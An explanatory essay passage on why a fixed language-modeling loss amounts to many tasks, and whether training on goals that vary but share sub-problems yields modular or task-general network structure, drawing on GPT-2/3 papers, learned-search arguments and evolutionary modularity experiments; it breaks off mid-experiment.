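# Prompts as changing goals under a fixed language-modeling loss

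## How one prediction loss comes to contain many tasks

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, developers run an enormous collection of text through the network, compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and slightly adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, to make that token more probable. This process lowers the *language-modeling loss*, which is the average, over all the tokens, of minus the natural log of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 for a token given a probability of one half, and 4.6 for a token given one in a hundred. It is calculated the same way throughout pretraining and for every kind of text, from sonnets to tax forms.

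A few words around a sentence can change what counts as a good next-token prediction, even when the sentence itself stays the same. Take the sentence "The train was late again, but the staff were kind." If the words "Translate into French" come before it, the next token should begin a French sentence, most likely "Le". If the prompt asks for a summary in three words, the next token might be "Late". If it asks whether the passenger's review is positive, negative or mixed, the next token should be "mixed".

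A *task* is the input-output rule or kind of text that a given context calls for. Translating is a task, and so is continuing a recipe or a line of dialogue. During pretraining the model receives only text, with no separate task label. The part of the text that indicates which task applies is the *task cue*. A cue can be an instruction, a few worked examples, or just the layout of a page. *In-context learning* is doing a task specified by examples or other text in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights.

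The task changes from one document to the next while the loss stays the same, so one can describe pretraining as practice on rapidly changing goals, which the model has to infer from the text. If that description is right, the practice might produce general mechanisms that the network reuses across tasks, or separate parts for separate tasks.

### The loss as an average over hidden tasks

Suppose each document arises in two stages. First comes a task z, with probability p(z). Then comes a text x of T tokens, with a probability p(x | z) that depends on the task. Write q for the model's predictions. The loss is then

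$$L(q)=\sum_z p(z)\,L_z(q),\qquad L_z(q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(\cdot\mid z)}\Big[-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

where L_z is the average penalty on texts of task z alone and the outer sum weights each task by how common it is. Note that z is nowhere among the inputs of q, which has only the earlier tokens to go on.

In *Some intuitions about large language models*, the AI researcher Jason Wei similarly writes the loss as a weighted average over a vast number of tasks, each with a tiny weight. Completing "The capital of Denmark is" tests world knowledge, completing "3 + 8 + 4 =" tests arithmetic, and many other tasks are odder, such as predicting where a comma goes. The average can hide uneven progress across these tasks. Wei points out that when the loss falls from 4 to 3, the model's grammar may already have been perfect while its arithmetic improves greatly.

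To find the q that makes L smallest, fix one opening stretch of text and consider all the documents that begin with it. They may belong to several tasks, and q has to give a single set of probabilities for all of them. The expected penalty at that point equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true next-token probabilities and q. This divergence is a measure of mismatch that is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. So the best q is the true distribution of next tokens given the text so far, and expanding that over tasks gives

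$$q^*(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_z p(z\mid x_{<t})\;p(x_t\mid x_{<t},z)$$

The first factor is the probability of each task given the text so far. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to p(z), how common the task is, times p(x_{<t} | z), how likely that text is under the task. The second factor is the correct prediction if the task were known. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) describes the two factors as inferring the hidden variable and conditioning on it. They correspond to *task inference*, working out which task applies, and *task execution*, applying it to the query.

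This example applies the formula to invented numbers. Nine in ten lists of word pairs on the web pair opposites, and one in ten pairs English words with French ones. After "cold →", an opposites list continues with "hot" nine times in ten, and a French list continues with "froid" nine times in ten. Without more context, the best predictor gives "hot" a probability of 0.81 and "froid" 0.09. Putting the pair "big → grand" in front changes this prediction without changing the loss or the weights. If "grand" follows "big" half the time in a French list and once in a thousand in an opposites list, the probability of the French task rises from 0.10 to 0.98. The prediction after "cold →" then becomes 0.88 for "froid" and under 0.02 for "hot".

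The result predates its application to chatbots. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega and colleagues (2019) showed that the mixture minimises log loss over a distribution of tasks, and warned against reading it as a static average, since it adapts as the text goes on. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) describe the corresponding training loop, which repeatedly clears the network's context, draws a task, generates a sequence from it, and takes a step that lowers the loss on that sequence. If the network is expressive enough and training fully converges, its predictions become nearly indistinguishable from those of the mixture.

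The best-known version for language is in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), where the hidden variable is a concept that runs through a whole document. Biographies, for example, tend to go from name to nationality to occupation, and a model that infers this pattern predicts the next sentence better. A prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with German and Mahatma Gandhi with Indian, then stops at "Marie Curie was", doesn't read like a real biography, because real biographies do not jump from a nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the model still infers the right concept as the examples accumulate, provided each example adds more information about the concept than is lost to the unusual format. The proof assumes that a simple chain of hidden states generates each document, that the model fits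 the training distribution exactly, and that the prompt's concept is among those in the training data.

Real pretraining meets none of these conditions exactly. Genewein and colleagues list limited data, limited expressivity, imperfect optimisation and unfamiliar inputs as reasons why a large model may fall short of the ideal, though they expect better models to come closer to it. Even with better training, the mixture formula cannot establish that a network contains anything corresponding to z, because the formula follows from the rules of probability for any hidden variable we define, whether topic, author, language or task. The loss is also a weak guide to this, since Xie and colleagues found in synthetic experiments that larger models did better at in-context learning than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss.

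### Tasks as text: GPT-2 and GPT-3

The idea that a plain language model is a multitask learner became prominent with OpenAI's GPT-2. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) observed that learning one task means estimating p(output | input), while a general system needs p(output | input, task), because the same input can call for different outputs. Earlier multitask systems often built the task into the architecture, for instance with a separate encoder and decoder for each task. But the task can instead be specified in text, so that a translation example becomes a single sequence containing the words "translate to french", then the English text, then the French text.

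Radford and colleagues pointed out that the supervised loss for translation counts only the French tokens, while the language-modeling loss counts every token, including the French ones. A model at the global minimum of the language-modeling loss is therefore also at the global minimum of the translation loss. That minimum is hard to reach. In preliminary trials, sufficiently large models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

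"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" speculates that a model with enough capacity, trained on ordinary web text, would start to infer and perform the tasks demonstrated in the text in order to predict it better. The paper's web data did contain such demonstrations. In one example of translation, a speaker who hates the word "perfume" finds it "somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'" The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, matched or beat three of four baseline systems on a reading-comprehension test without using the test's 127,000 or more training examples. This result is evidence about the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show which parts of the network produced that behaviour or whether the same parts were used for other tasks.

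*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how a language model learns in terms of two loops. In the outer loop, pretraining changes the weights over the whole corpus and the model develops a broad set of skills. In the inner loop, within a single sequence, the weights stay fixed and the model uses those skills to adapt to the task. The paper calls the inner loop in-context learning and the two-loop structure meta-learning. Its model, GPT-3, had 175 billion weights. On a trivia benchmark it scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one worked example and 71.2% with several, as one would expect if examples make the task clearer.

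However, Wei cites work in which GPT-3 did almost as well when the examples had random labels, which suggests that the examples mostly showed it the format and the possible answers. Larger models, by contrast, follow the labels in the examples even when they are flipped. Brown and colleagues stayed neutral on whether the inner loop learns a new task or recognises one from pretraining. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, have since found both modes in one small network.

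### From varied contexts to internal structure

An argument from this picture to the inside of the network needs three steps.

1. Different contexts set different tasks under one loss. Radford and colleagues, Brown and colleagues and Wei all hold some version of this, and the mixture formula makes it precise.
2. The tasks share sub-problems. Translating, summarising and labelling the train sentence all require working out who was late and who was kind. For organisms and logic circuits, John Wentworth's 2019 post *Evolution of Modularity* makes the same point: animals in different environments face different combinations of the same needs, such as breathing, eating and moving.
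3. Training under such variation selects for a particular internal organisation. The support for this step comes mainly from evolutionary simulations with *modularly varying goals*, meaning a sequence of training goals that differ from one another but are built from the same sub-problems.

These premises come from separate literatures. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers make no prediction about internal organisation, and Wentworth's 2019 post is about evolution. *Project Intro: Selection Theorems for Modularity* (2022), a post from the training programme AI Safety Camp, comes closest to connecting the premises. It asks whether stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of updating weights on small random batches of data, might itself act like a variation in goals, but does not answer the question.

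Step 3 is the least secure, because the same post describes how the selection could work but notes that this does not yet show whether training will select such networks. It calls a switch from one loss to another modular if two networks exist, one good at each loss, whose weights differ only inside a single part. After the switch, a tangled network might have to change nearly all its weights, while a well-divided one has to change only those in one part. If that part holds a tenth of the weights, the optimiser has a tenth as many dimensions to search. The well-divided network therefore adapts faster, which would favour it in selection.

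The evolutionary mechanism works entirely through the weights. When the goal switches, networks whose weights can adapt quickly have the advantage. In pretraining on text, each batch mixes many documents, so each update averages over many tasks, and the weights never have to readapt to a switch in the loss. Only the input switches, and the model has to handle that through its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while reading. The evolutionary result therefore does not automatically carry over to pretraining. If pretraining favours reuse, this is probably because capacity and training time are limited, so a component that lowers the loss on a thousand tasks is more likely to be learned than one that helps with a single task.

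### A module for each job, or one mechanism that takes the task as input

Most current language models are transformers, networks of stacked layers that each contain *attention heads* and neurons. At every token position, an attention head assigns a weight to each earlier position and brings information forward from those with the most weight. Neurons then process each position separately. Heads and neurons read from the *residual stream*, a running vector of activations at each position that passes from layer to layer, and add their results back into it. A *circuit* is the set of heads and neurons causally responsible for a given behaviour.

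A *module* is a part of a network that does one job and can be changed or removed with little effect on other jobs. The modular conclusion is that training on varied tasks with common sub-problems gives the network a module for each task or sub-problem. Wentworth summarizes the biological case as "modularity in the system evolves to match modularity in the environment". *Evolution of Modularity* contrasts this with the ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins. The demands on the ribosome hardly ever change, and most of its pieces have no obvious job of their own.

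The rival conclusion is that training produces *task-general machinery*: components that serve many tasks and take the current task as an input, much as a calculator takes the operation as well as the numbers. Its most ambitious form also comes from Wentworth. The 2022 post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* assumes that trained AI systems in general will contain a retargetable search process, a single mechanism that finds ways to reach whatever goal it is given. One argument for this in the comments is that people do very different tasks without a separate faculty for each. One person's job over a couple of years included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and moderating online debates. Another argument is that solving a hard problem means splitting it into smaller ones, and a search process that accepts any goal can run again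 on each piece. *Searching for Search* (2022), a post written at the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that a general search cannot have its target built in, so something else in the network has to supply it.

Why would variety favour such a mechanism? Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give a toy model. Suppose an environment has N kinds of situation, each requiring a completely different policy. Training has P units of optimisation to spend, where one unit halves the set of candidate policies. It can spend them on tuning the network for each situation in advance, or on building a searcher that supplies x units afresh in whatever situation comes up. If that searcher costs f(x) to build, each situation receives

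$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

If f(x) = x² and P = 10,000, the best x for 10 situations is 5, and nearly all of the roughly 1,000 units that each situation receives come from advance tuning. With 100 situations, the best x is 50, which is 40% of a total of 125. With 1,000 situations, the whole budget goes into the searcher. Search provides a larger share as the number of situations grows because the tuning has to be divided among them, while the full power of the searcher is available in each one.

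Hubinger and colleagues say their model makes many questionable simplifying assumptions. For language, the most serious problem is the assumption that each situation needs a completely distinct policy, because it contradicts step 2. Where tasks share sub-problems, tuning for one carries over to others, and tuned parts stay competitive at much higher N. This overlap, which the modular conclusion needs, therefore weakens this particular case for search. Hubinger and colleagues also expect a penalty on running time to favour ready-made heuristics.

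Critics in the thread under Wentworth's post argued that specialised shortcuts are usually much faster than general methods but often work for only one goal. The chess engine Stockfish relies on tables of solved endgames, which would be useless if the goal became to hold as many pawns as possible. The reply was that many shortcuts depend on the surroundings, not the goal. For example, straight-line distance, which ignores a maze's walls, is a useful guide between any two points in the maze. Neither side offered measurements. One critic came to accept the recursive design as plausible but still expected trained systems to be mostly tuned to their domains.

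Transformers add their own difficulties. *Searching for Search* notes that information moves only upward through the layers, which limits how many sequential steps the model can compute for a single prediction. Layers also don't share weights, so the model has to learn a subroutine twice if two layers need it. A model that writes out its reasoning can partly get around these limits, because each token it writes triggers another pass through the same layers.

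Someone who doubts that language models perform search can still accept that they contain task-general machinery. An attention head that finds the previous occurrence of the current word and copies whatever followed it is useful in lists, computer code and song lyrics, yet it has no goal. Much of the case for generality could hold even if nobody ever found anything like Wentworth's search process in a language model.

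### Telling the outcomes apart

A third, intermediate outcome is a network with a shared core that processes the text and identifies the task, plus *task-specific parts* that each matter for one task or family of tasks and little for others. A network could also share its early layers and specialise in the later ones, or the reverse.

Predictions alone cannot distinguish the three. A network could compute the mixture formula with a thousand separate predictors and a set of weights over them, or with one mechanism that takes the inferred task as an input, and it would output the same probabilities either way. *EMO* (2026) provides a practical example with a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks, or experts. In EMO, all the tokens of a document had to draw on a common pool of experts, and groups of experts came to specialise in high-level tasks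 and capabilities. The full model performed as well as standard mixture-of-experts models, so the greater specialisation did not reduce general performance.

Researchers can learn more by intervening inside the network. In *ablation*, they switch off or replace a component's activity to see which abilities suffer. They can also leave the components alone and replace only the activations that seem to record the current task. In work on *task vectors*, researchers extract these activations from a model reading examples and insert them while the model processes a prompt without examples.

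| Outcome | Ablating what matters most for one task | Replacing only the record of the task | New mixtures of familiar sub-problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A module for each task or sub-problem | That task fails, along with any that share the sub-problem; the rest barely change | Different components take over the work | Possible if existing modules can be connected |
| Task-general machinery | Most tasks suffer to a similar degree | The same components carry out the new task | Possible wherever the cue is clear |
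| Shared core with specialised parts | Some ablations hurt nearly everything, others one family of tasks | The core keeps working while the specialised parts change over | Depends on whether the specialised parts can combine |

Selective damage is the easiest of these results to interpret, and Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for it across 46 tasks in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. Broad damage is more ambiguous. Ablating a component that tracks word order would harm translation, summarization and sentiment analysis, even if the component did the same thing in every task. A component counts as task-general machinery only if it does different work when the task changes, so broad damage must be paired with the replacement test. The categories also overlap, because a module for a sub-problem that occurs in almost every text, such as finding the subject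 of a verb, would look much like part of a shared core in an ablation experiment.

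## Circuits evolved under goals that share sub-problems

Organisms consist of fairly independent units, such as organs and signalling pathways, but networks evolved on a computer are usually tangled. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) suggested that this difference may arise because real environments change in a modular way, which the usual simulations leave out. They evolved networks while repeatedly switching between goals with shared sub-goals, which they called modularly varying goals. Modular networks evolved, although the scoring did not reward modularity. The post *Evolution of Modularity* brought this result into discussions of AI alignment.

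### Logic circuits and a toy retina

The circuits consisted of NAND gates, which have two inputs and output 0 only when both are 1. Each circuit's genome was a string of bits that encoded how its gates connected. The program started with random genomes, mutated them, and in each generation favoured the circuits that gave the right output for the largest share of possible inputs.

One goal was (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z). XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so the circuit had to compute whether x differed from y and w differed from z. Every 20 generations, the goal switched between this and (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z), which needs the same two XORs.

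*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) shows typical circuits from this work. With a constant goal, evolution found a 10-gate circuit that didn't divide into parts. With switching goals, it found an 11-gate circuit with three modules, one for each XOR and a third that computed AND or OR, depending on the current goal. Under a constant goal, the modular design tends to disappear even if the population starts with it, because so many mutations add a connection between modules that at least one of them nearly always improves the score.

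Kashtan and Alon also evolved a small neural network that looked at a "retina" four pixels wide and two pixels high. Certain pixel patterns counted as objects on the left, and others as objects on the right. The goal alternated between reporting whether there were objects on both sides and whether there was an object on at least one side. Networks evolved only for the "both" goal were not modular. Networks evolved under alternating goals had a module for each side and a small final part that combined the two, and only this final part had to change when the goal switched.

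To measure modularity they used a score from network science. It starts by dividing the nodes of a network into groups and asking how many connections stay inside a group, compared with what chance would produce:

$$Q=\sum_s\left[\frac{l_s}{L}-\left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

Here L is the number of connections in the network, l_s is the number inside group s, and d_s is the number of connection ends at the nodes of group s. Two triangles joined by a single connection have seven connections, six of them inside a triangle, so Q is 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. A search program tries many groupings and keeps the one with the highest Q. The final score, Q_m, is this Q minus the average Q of randomised networks, rescaled so that the maximum is 1. In the 2009 model, tangled networks score around 0, modular ones typically score above 0.2, and a network scores 1 if each output depends on a single,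 separate input.

The score measures only wiring. Two connections that cancel each other out still count as two. Calculating Q for a neural network also requires converting the network into a graph, and a team at AI Safety Camp found in 2022 that different conversions gave very different results for the same network. Even a high Q_m is therefore only indirect evidence that the parts work independently.

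The way the circuits adapted gives better evidence on function. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, evolved circuits under goals in which one XOR at a time turned into its opposite, EQ, which is true when its two inputs are equal. After a few thousand generations, the circuits often adapted to a switch within a single generation and usually needed only one or two mutations, even though the switch had changed about half of the correct outputs. Circuits that had evolved under one constant goal took about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations to adapt.

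Parter and colleagues then looked for positions in the genome whose content tracked the current goal. One circuit had two such positions, which they called "genetic triggers". A mutation at a trigger switched a whole module between XOR and EQ. A couple of bits in the genome thus recorded the circuit's current goal, and mutation and selection had to rewrite them each time the goal changed.

### A model that can be solved by hand

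Simulations like these show that something happens without making it clear why. For the 2009 paper, Kashtan and colleagues replaced the circuit with a matrix A, a square table of numbers that turns an input vector v into an output vector Av. A goal is one or more pairs of an input v and a desired output u. The fitness of A is a benefit, which falls with the squared error of its outputs, minus a cost proportional to the sum of its squared entries. Maximising this fitness is the same as minimising

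$$\mathcal{L}(A)=\lVert AV-U\rVert^2+\varepsilon\lVert A\rVert^2$$

where the columns of V and U are the inputs and desired outputs, the double bars with a square mean the sum of squared entries, and ε is a small positive number. The cost term represents the burden on a cell of making its parts, and resembles the measured cost of producing proteins in the bacterium *E. coli*. It also has exactly the form of *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights that is common in machine learning. A evolves by moving in the direction that raises fitness fastest, so mathematically the model is a one-layer linear neural network trained by gradient descent with weight decay.

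A modular matrix has its non-zero entries in blocks along the diagonal, so that each group of outputs depends only on its own group of inputs. The smallest example has two inputs and two outputs. Let the goal be v = u = (1, 1), which means that an input of (1, 1) should come out unchanged. The top row of A then has to satisfy a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1. Infinitely many rows do, and the cheapest is (1/2, 1/2), because splitting a number into equal parts gives the smallest sum of squares. The bottom row works the same way. When ε is very small, the best matrix for this goal is therefore the one on the left, where both outputs depend on both inputs:

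$$A_{\text{one goal}}=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&1/2\\1/2&1/2\end{pmatrix}\qquad A_{\text{both goals}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The identity matrix on the right also satisfies the goal, but its penalty is 2ε instead of ε. A second goal, v = u = (1, −1), requires a₁₁ − a₁₂ = 1, and the only first row that satisfies both equations is (1, 0). Alternating between the two goals takes A to the identity, which is fully modular. The identity has the higher penalty on either goal alone, and its only advantage is that it satisfies both.

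The model also explains why evolution is faster when the goals vary. With the goal (1, 1) alone, the top row moves quickly towards the line a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1, at a rate of 2(2 + ε). After that, only the small cost term moves it along the line towards (1/2, 1/2), and the rate falls to 2ε. If ε is 0.01, this second stage is about 200 times slower than the first. When the goals alternate quickly, errors push the row in both directions and it converges at a rate of 2(1 + ε), about 100 times faster than the second stage. Kashtan and colleagues found that the speedup in the matrix model grows in proportion to the time evolution takes under a constant goal. In earlier simulations of logic circuits, the speedup grew roughly as that time to the power 0.7.

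### Fast switching and the average loss

What happens as the switches become more frequent? Let L₁ and L₂ be the losses for the two goals, and suppose that each goal lasts for a time τ/2 before the other replaces it. Over one full cycle, gradient descent changes A by

$$\Delta A=-\frac{\tau}{2}\nabla L_1(A)-\frac{\tau}{2}\nabla L_2(A)+O(\tau^2)=-\tau\,\nabla\!\left[\frac{L_1+L_2}{2}\right]\!(A)+O(\tau^2)$$

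The O(τ²) term arises because A has already moved slightly when the second goal begins. As τ shrinks, this term becomes negligible and the formula describes ordinary gradient descent on the average of the two losses. Kashtan and colleagues use this limit to prove their general results. Very fast switching is equivalent to minimizing the average loss over goals, weighted by the time spent on each.

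The average loss does not change over time. In the two-by-two example, its minimum is the identity matrix divided by 1 + ε, and a program that trained on both pairs at every step would reach it as fast as one that switched rapidly between them. So when one solution fits all the goals, varying them over time has no advantage over a fixed mixed loss. Having several goals still matters because each contributes an equation the others don't, but their order doesn't matter. Kashtan and colleagues describe the evolving matrix as remembering the previous goal, and they list as a limitation of their linear model that it can also satisfy the goals when they appear simultaneously.

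The speedup from switching goals is measured against one constant goal, which supplies only part of the information needed to find the common solution. A constant mixture of both goals would be a fairer comparison, and in the linear model switching has no advantage over it.

Nor does variety always lead to modules. Suppose (1, 1) should become (2, 0) and (1, −1) should become (0, 2). The only matrix that does both is

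$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

in which every input affects every output. Training on these two goals would find this matrix just as quickly as it found the identity. Kashtan and colleagues note that such cases exist, and they prove that the blocks of the evolved matrix match the blocks of correlation between inputs and outputs across the goals. Varied goals thus help the optimiser find a rule that they all share, and the result is modular if that rule is modular. For pretraining on text, this makes the second step of the argument, that tasks share sub-problems, more important than the fact that the task keeps changing.

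Random goals usually have no shared rule. In the three-dimensional version of the model, each row of A has three entries and each goal supplies two equations, so the solutions to one goal form a line. Two lines chosen at random in three dimensions almost never cross. Switching between two random goals kept the matrix near the place where their lines came closest, which was a poor solution to both. Kashtan and colleagues call this "confusion".

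Modularity also declined once the goals stopped varying. If the goal (1, −1) is removed in the two-by-two case, the top row slowly returns from (1, 0) to (1/2, 1/2), over a time proportional to 1/ε. Kashtan and colleagues conclude that goals have to keep changing for modular structure to last. In their linear model, however, a constant mixture of the goals would preserve it just as well, because both goals would always be present.

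### How slowly the goals must change for the weights to follow

When the goals need slightly different solutions, the outcome depends on how fast the goals switch. Kashtan and colleagues tried two three-dimensional goals with the same modular structure, but with one matrix entry equal to 1 under the first goal and 1.1 under the second. A modular structure evolved quickly, and the matrix then moved back and forth between the two solutions, provided each goal lasted long enough for the matrix to reach its solution.

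A single weight shows how this depends on timing. Suppose the weight should be 1.0 under one goal and 1.1 under the other, and moves towards the current target at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. If each goal lasts for five times the weight's response time, the weight covers 99% of the gap between the two values after each switch. If each goal lasts for only a tenth of the response time, the weight covers 5% of the gap and stays close to 1.05, which is slightly wrong for both goals.

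In the 2005 circuit experiments, goals changed slowly relative to how fast circuits could adapt. Each goal lasted 20 generations, and in closely related experiments from 2008, a well-adapted circuit often needed only one generation to adapt to a new goal. Pretraining on shuffled text is close to the opposite extreme. Every update already averages over many tasks, so the weights have no time to adapt to any one of them and settle near the minimum of the average loss.

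Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, tested a wide range of switching speeds in a simulated gene network, where genes turn one another up or down until they reach a final pattern. The three target patterns were different combinations of the same four parts, like insects with or without front wings, back wings or antennae. Every run lasted 24 million generations, and the researchers changed only how long each target lasted before switching.

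| Generations before each switch | Patterns that the evolved network produced |
|---|---|
| 2 | One pattern that matched none of the three targets |
| 40,000 | All three targets and three new combinations of the same parts |
| 2 million | The first two targets |
| 4 million | The first target only |

Under the fastest switching, the network produced a pattern in which each feature took the form most common among the three targets. This was the best single pattern on average. Kouvaris and colleagues compare slow switching to a high learning rate in machine learning, because the network adapts further to each target before the next one arrives. The three new combinations suggest that the network learned some of the modular structure of its environment, but only at intermediate speeds. No switching speed alone produced the whole family of patterns.

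### Goals that disagree about the same input

When there is an object on one side only, the retina goals require different outputs for the same input, 0 under AND and 1 under OR. The goals in the two-by-two matrix example never conflicted in this way, because one was about the input (1, 1) and the other about (1, −1). The last column shows the best the network can do on average if the two retina goals are equally common and nothing in the input indicates which one applies.

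| Objects on the retina | Answer under AND | Answer under OR | Best estimate without knowing the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One side only | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both sides | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An estimate of 1/2 gives a log loss of 0.69 every time the middle row comes up, and a larger network can't reduce this. Without a cue, the network can answer correctly under both goals only by changing its weights after each switch, which works if the switches are far enough apart. In this situation, evolution favoured circuits that were easy to rewire.

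The two goals become one fixed function if the network has one more input, c, which is 0 when the goal is AND and 1 when it is OR. Let L be 1 when there is an object on the left, and R be 1 when there is one on the right. The answer is then 1 if at least two of L, R and c are 1. When c is 0, both L and R have to be 1, and when c is 1, either is enough. A single artificial neuron can compute this by adding up L, R and c and firing if the total reaches 2. Changing c from 0 to 1 in effect lowers the threshold for L plus R from 2 to 1. The same weights are right for both goals, so the program can shuffle AND and OR examples in any order without confusing the two.

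The cue also removes modular circuits' advantage of needing fewer changes at each switch, because no network now has to change its connections. A non-modular network that computes "at least two of L, R and c" gets the same score as one with a separate detector for each side. Modules could still develop for other reasons, for example because a network is too small to detect the left object twice, but goal switching would no longer be the cause.

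The genetic triggers of Parter and colleagues act much like c, since flipping a trigger bit makes the rest of the circuit compute a different function. But the circuit can acquire the right bit only after it has started making errors, through a mutation that then spreads through the population, whereas a cue arrives with the question. Language models are like the network with the cue. When a prompt leaves the task unclear, their best prediction is a compromise like the 1/2 in the table.

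These experiments used evolution or an idealised matrix, so one might ask whether ordinary gradient descent behaves in the same way when goals conflict and there is no cue. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, studied this in a network that computes

$$y=\sum_{p} c^{p}\,W^{p}x$$

Each W^p is a matrix of weights and each c^p is a single adjustable number, a *gate*, that sets how much its matrix contributes to the output. The main experiment used two matrices and two tasks that required unrelated outputs for the same input. The tasks alternated in blocks, and the network received no signal about which was active or when they switched. Gradient descent adjusted both the matrices and the gates, but the gates learned much faster. Penalties discouraged negative gate values and kept the gates' total size near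 one.

At first, both matrices changed at every switch to fit the new task, overwriting what they had learned in the previous block. After several blocks, each matrix specialised in a different task, and the network then handled switches mostly by adjusting its gates. Sandbrink and colleagues traced this to a feedback loop. The more the matrices differ, the more clearly an error indicates which gate should open, so the gates move faster. Once a gate has closed, its matrix hardly changes, which protects what it has learned. In networks without the faster gates and the penalties, the matrices never specialised and had to relearn the task after every switch.

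This is a clear case of gradient descent producing a separate part for each task, and it depends on long blocks. Sandbrink and colleagues varied block length with total training time fixed, and longer blocks led to more specialisation. Their analysis of early training explains why. To a first approximation, each block undoes the previous block's effect on the difference between the two matrices. A small second-order effect remains and accumulates faster with longer blocks. With infinitely short blocks, it vanishes and nothing pushes the matrices apart. The same conditions also produced specialisation in an ordinary two-layer linear network without built-in gates, as long as the second layer learned faster and had suitable penalties.

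This evidence is more relevant to language models than the evolved circuits are, because the training method is the same. It suggests that any specialisation in large models is unlikely to come from alternating between tasks, since their training data are shuffled. The gates in this network also differ from a response to a prompt, because they are parameters that change only after the network makes errors and is corrected through the loss. A language model in use gets no such correction and has to work out the task from the text. The gated network could switch tasks without further training if its gates depended on a cue in the input, but Sandbrink and colleagues deliberately left such cues out.

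### Attempts to reproduce the effect

In 2022, the AI Safety Camp team tried and failed to reproduce the retina experiment. Their networks evolved into tangles under both the constant goal and alternating goals, even when the team varied the mutation rate, population size and selection method.

This failure is weaker evidence against the original finding than it might seem, because the team did not attempt the logic circuits, which are the best-known examples of evolved modules, and used a simpler rule for choosing parents than Kashtan and Alon had. The team was still working on a closer replication when it reported the failure. But it argued that an effect claimed to be this general should survive small changes in the setup, which seems fair. Nadav Kashtan still had the original code and was willing to share it, and the team later invited others to rerun the circuit experiment with it.

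*Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated gene networks under alternating target patterns and also found no increase in modularity for any combination of settings, even in a version where only half of the genes were involved. An earlier model by Espinosa-Soto and Wagner had become more modular with two partly overlapping targets, but those targets applied simultaneously. If this difference explains the discrepancy, then having several goals matters more than alternating between them, as the linear model would suggest. However, the two studies also represented genes differently and exposed the networks to different kinds of disturbance, so the cause remains uncertain.

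To explain its result, the AI Safety Camp team conjectured that some tangled networks may handle the switch from AND to OR even better than modular ones do. Such networks would be rare, but repeating the same switch thousands of times could lead the optimiser to select them. The network would then be fine-tuned to that switch, while modules would be better for changes it hasn't seen before. The team also acknowledged that its setup might not have been able to find modular solutions at all.

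Results from the logic circuits count somewhat against the conjecture. Parter and colleagues tested their evolved circuits on new goals. The circuits adapted quickly to new combinations of familiar sub-goals, and even to goals with one sub-goal they had never encountered. They adapted to randomly chosen goals as slowly as circuits that had evolved under a constant goal, or more slowly. Circuits fine-tuned to a few specific switches between goals should not have had an advantage on new goals that shared familiar sub-goals. The conjecture could still be right about the retina networks, a different system with only two goals.

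To prevent fine-tuning, the team proposed switching among a large set of random goals that all share the same sub-problems, never repeating a goal, so that the optimiser could not prepare for any particular switch. They expected this either to select directly for modules or to be too erratic for the optimiser to learn anything. There are other ways to get modules. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* reports that a penalty on connections produced them in nearly every trial on certain logic tasks.

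The team defined a switch between goals as modular if a network can handle it by changing a single part. A commenter pointed out that many networks could do their job with a tenth of their weights. Two unrelated goals could then each use the same tenth and leave the rest alone, and every switch would count as modular. The team agreed that the definition needed fixing.

The team asked whether stochastic gradient descent itself varies the goal because modern networks seem to be somewhat modular even when nobody has deliberately varied their goals. Each small batch defines a slightly different loss, but by the fast-switching argument, this could have only a limited effect. Over many small steps the differences between batches mostly average out, leaving a second-order effect like the one in Sandbrink and colleagues' network. Batches drawn from the same shuffled text also differ from one another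 far less than the AND and OR goals do.

The team suggested a test with modern methods that uses images of two handwritten digits side by side. The network has to output a times the first digit plus b times the second, and a and b change from time to time during training. Reading the two digits is the shared sub-problem. The team specified that the network should not receive a and b as inputs, so that it could learn about them only through the loss.

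One reader tried a small version of this. Some networks trained for 100 passes through the data on the plain sum of the two digits. For others, a and b were random whole numbers between −8 and 8, excluding zero, and changed every 10 passes. These networks spent the last 10 passes on the plain sum, so both groups finished on the same task. The reader then kept one digit fixed, replaced the other at random, and compared the network's activations before and after:

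$$\frac{\lVert v-w\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}}$$

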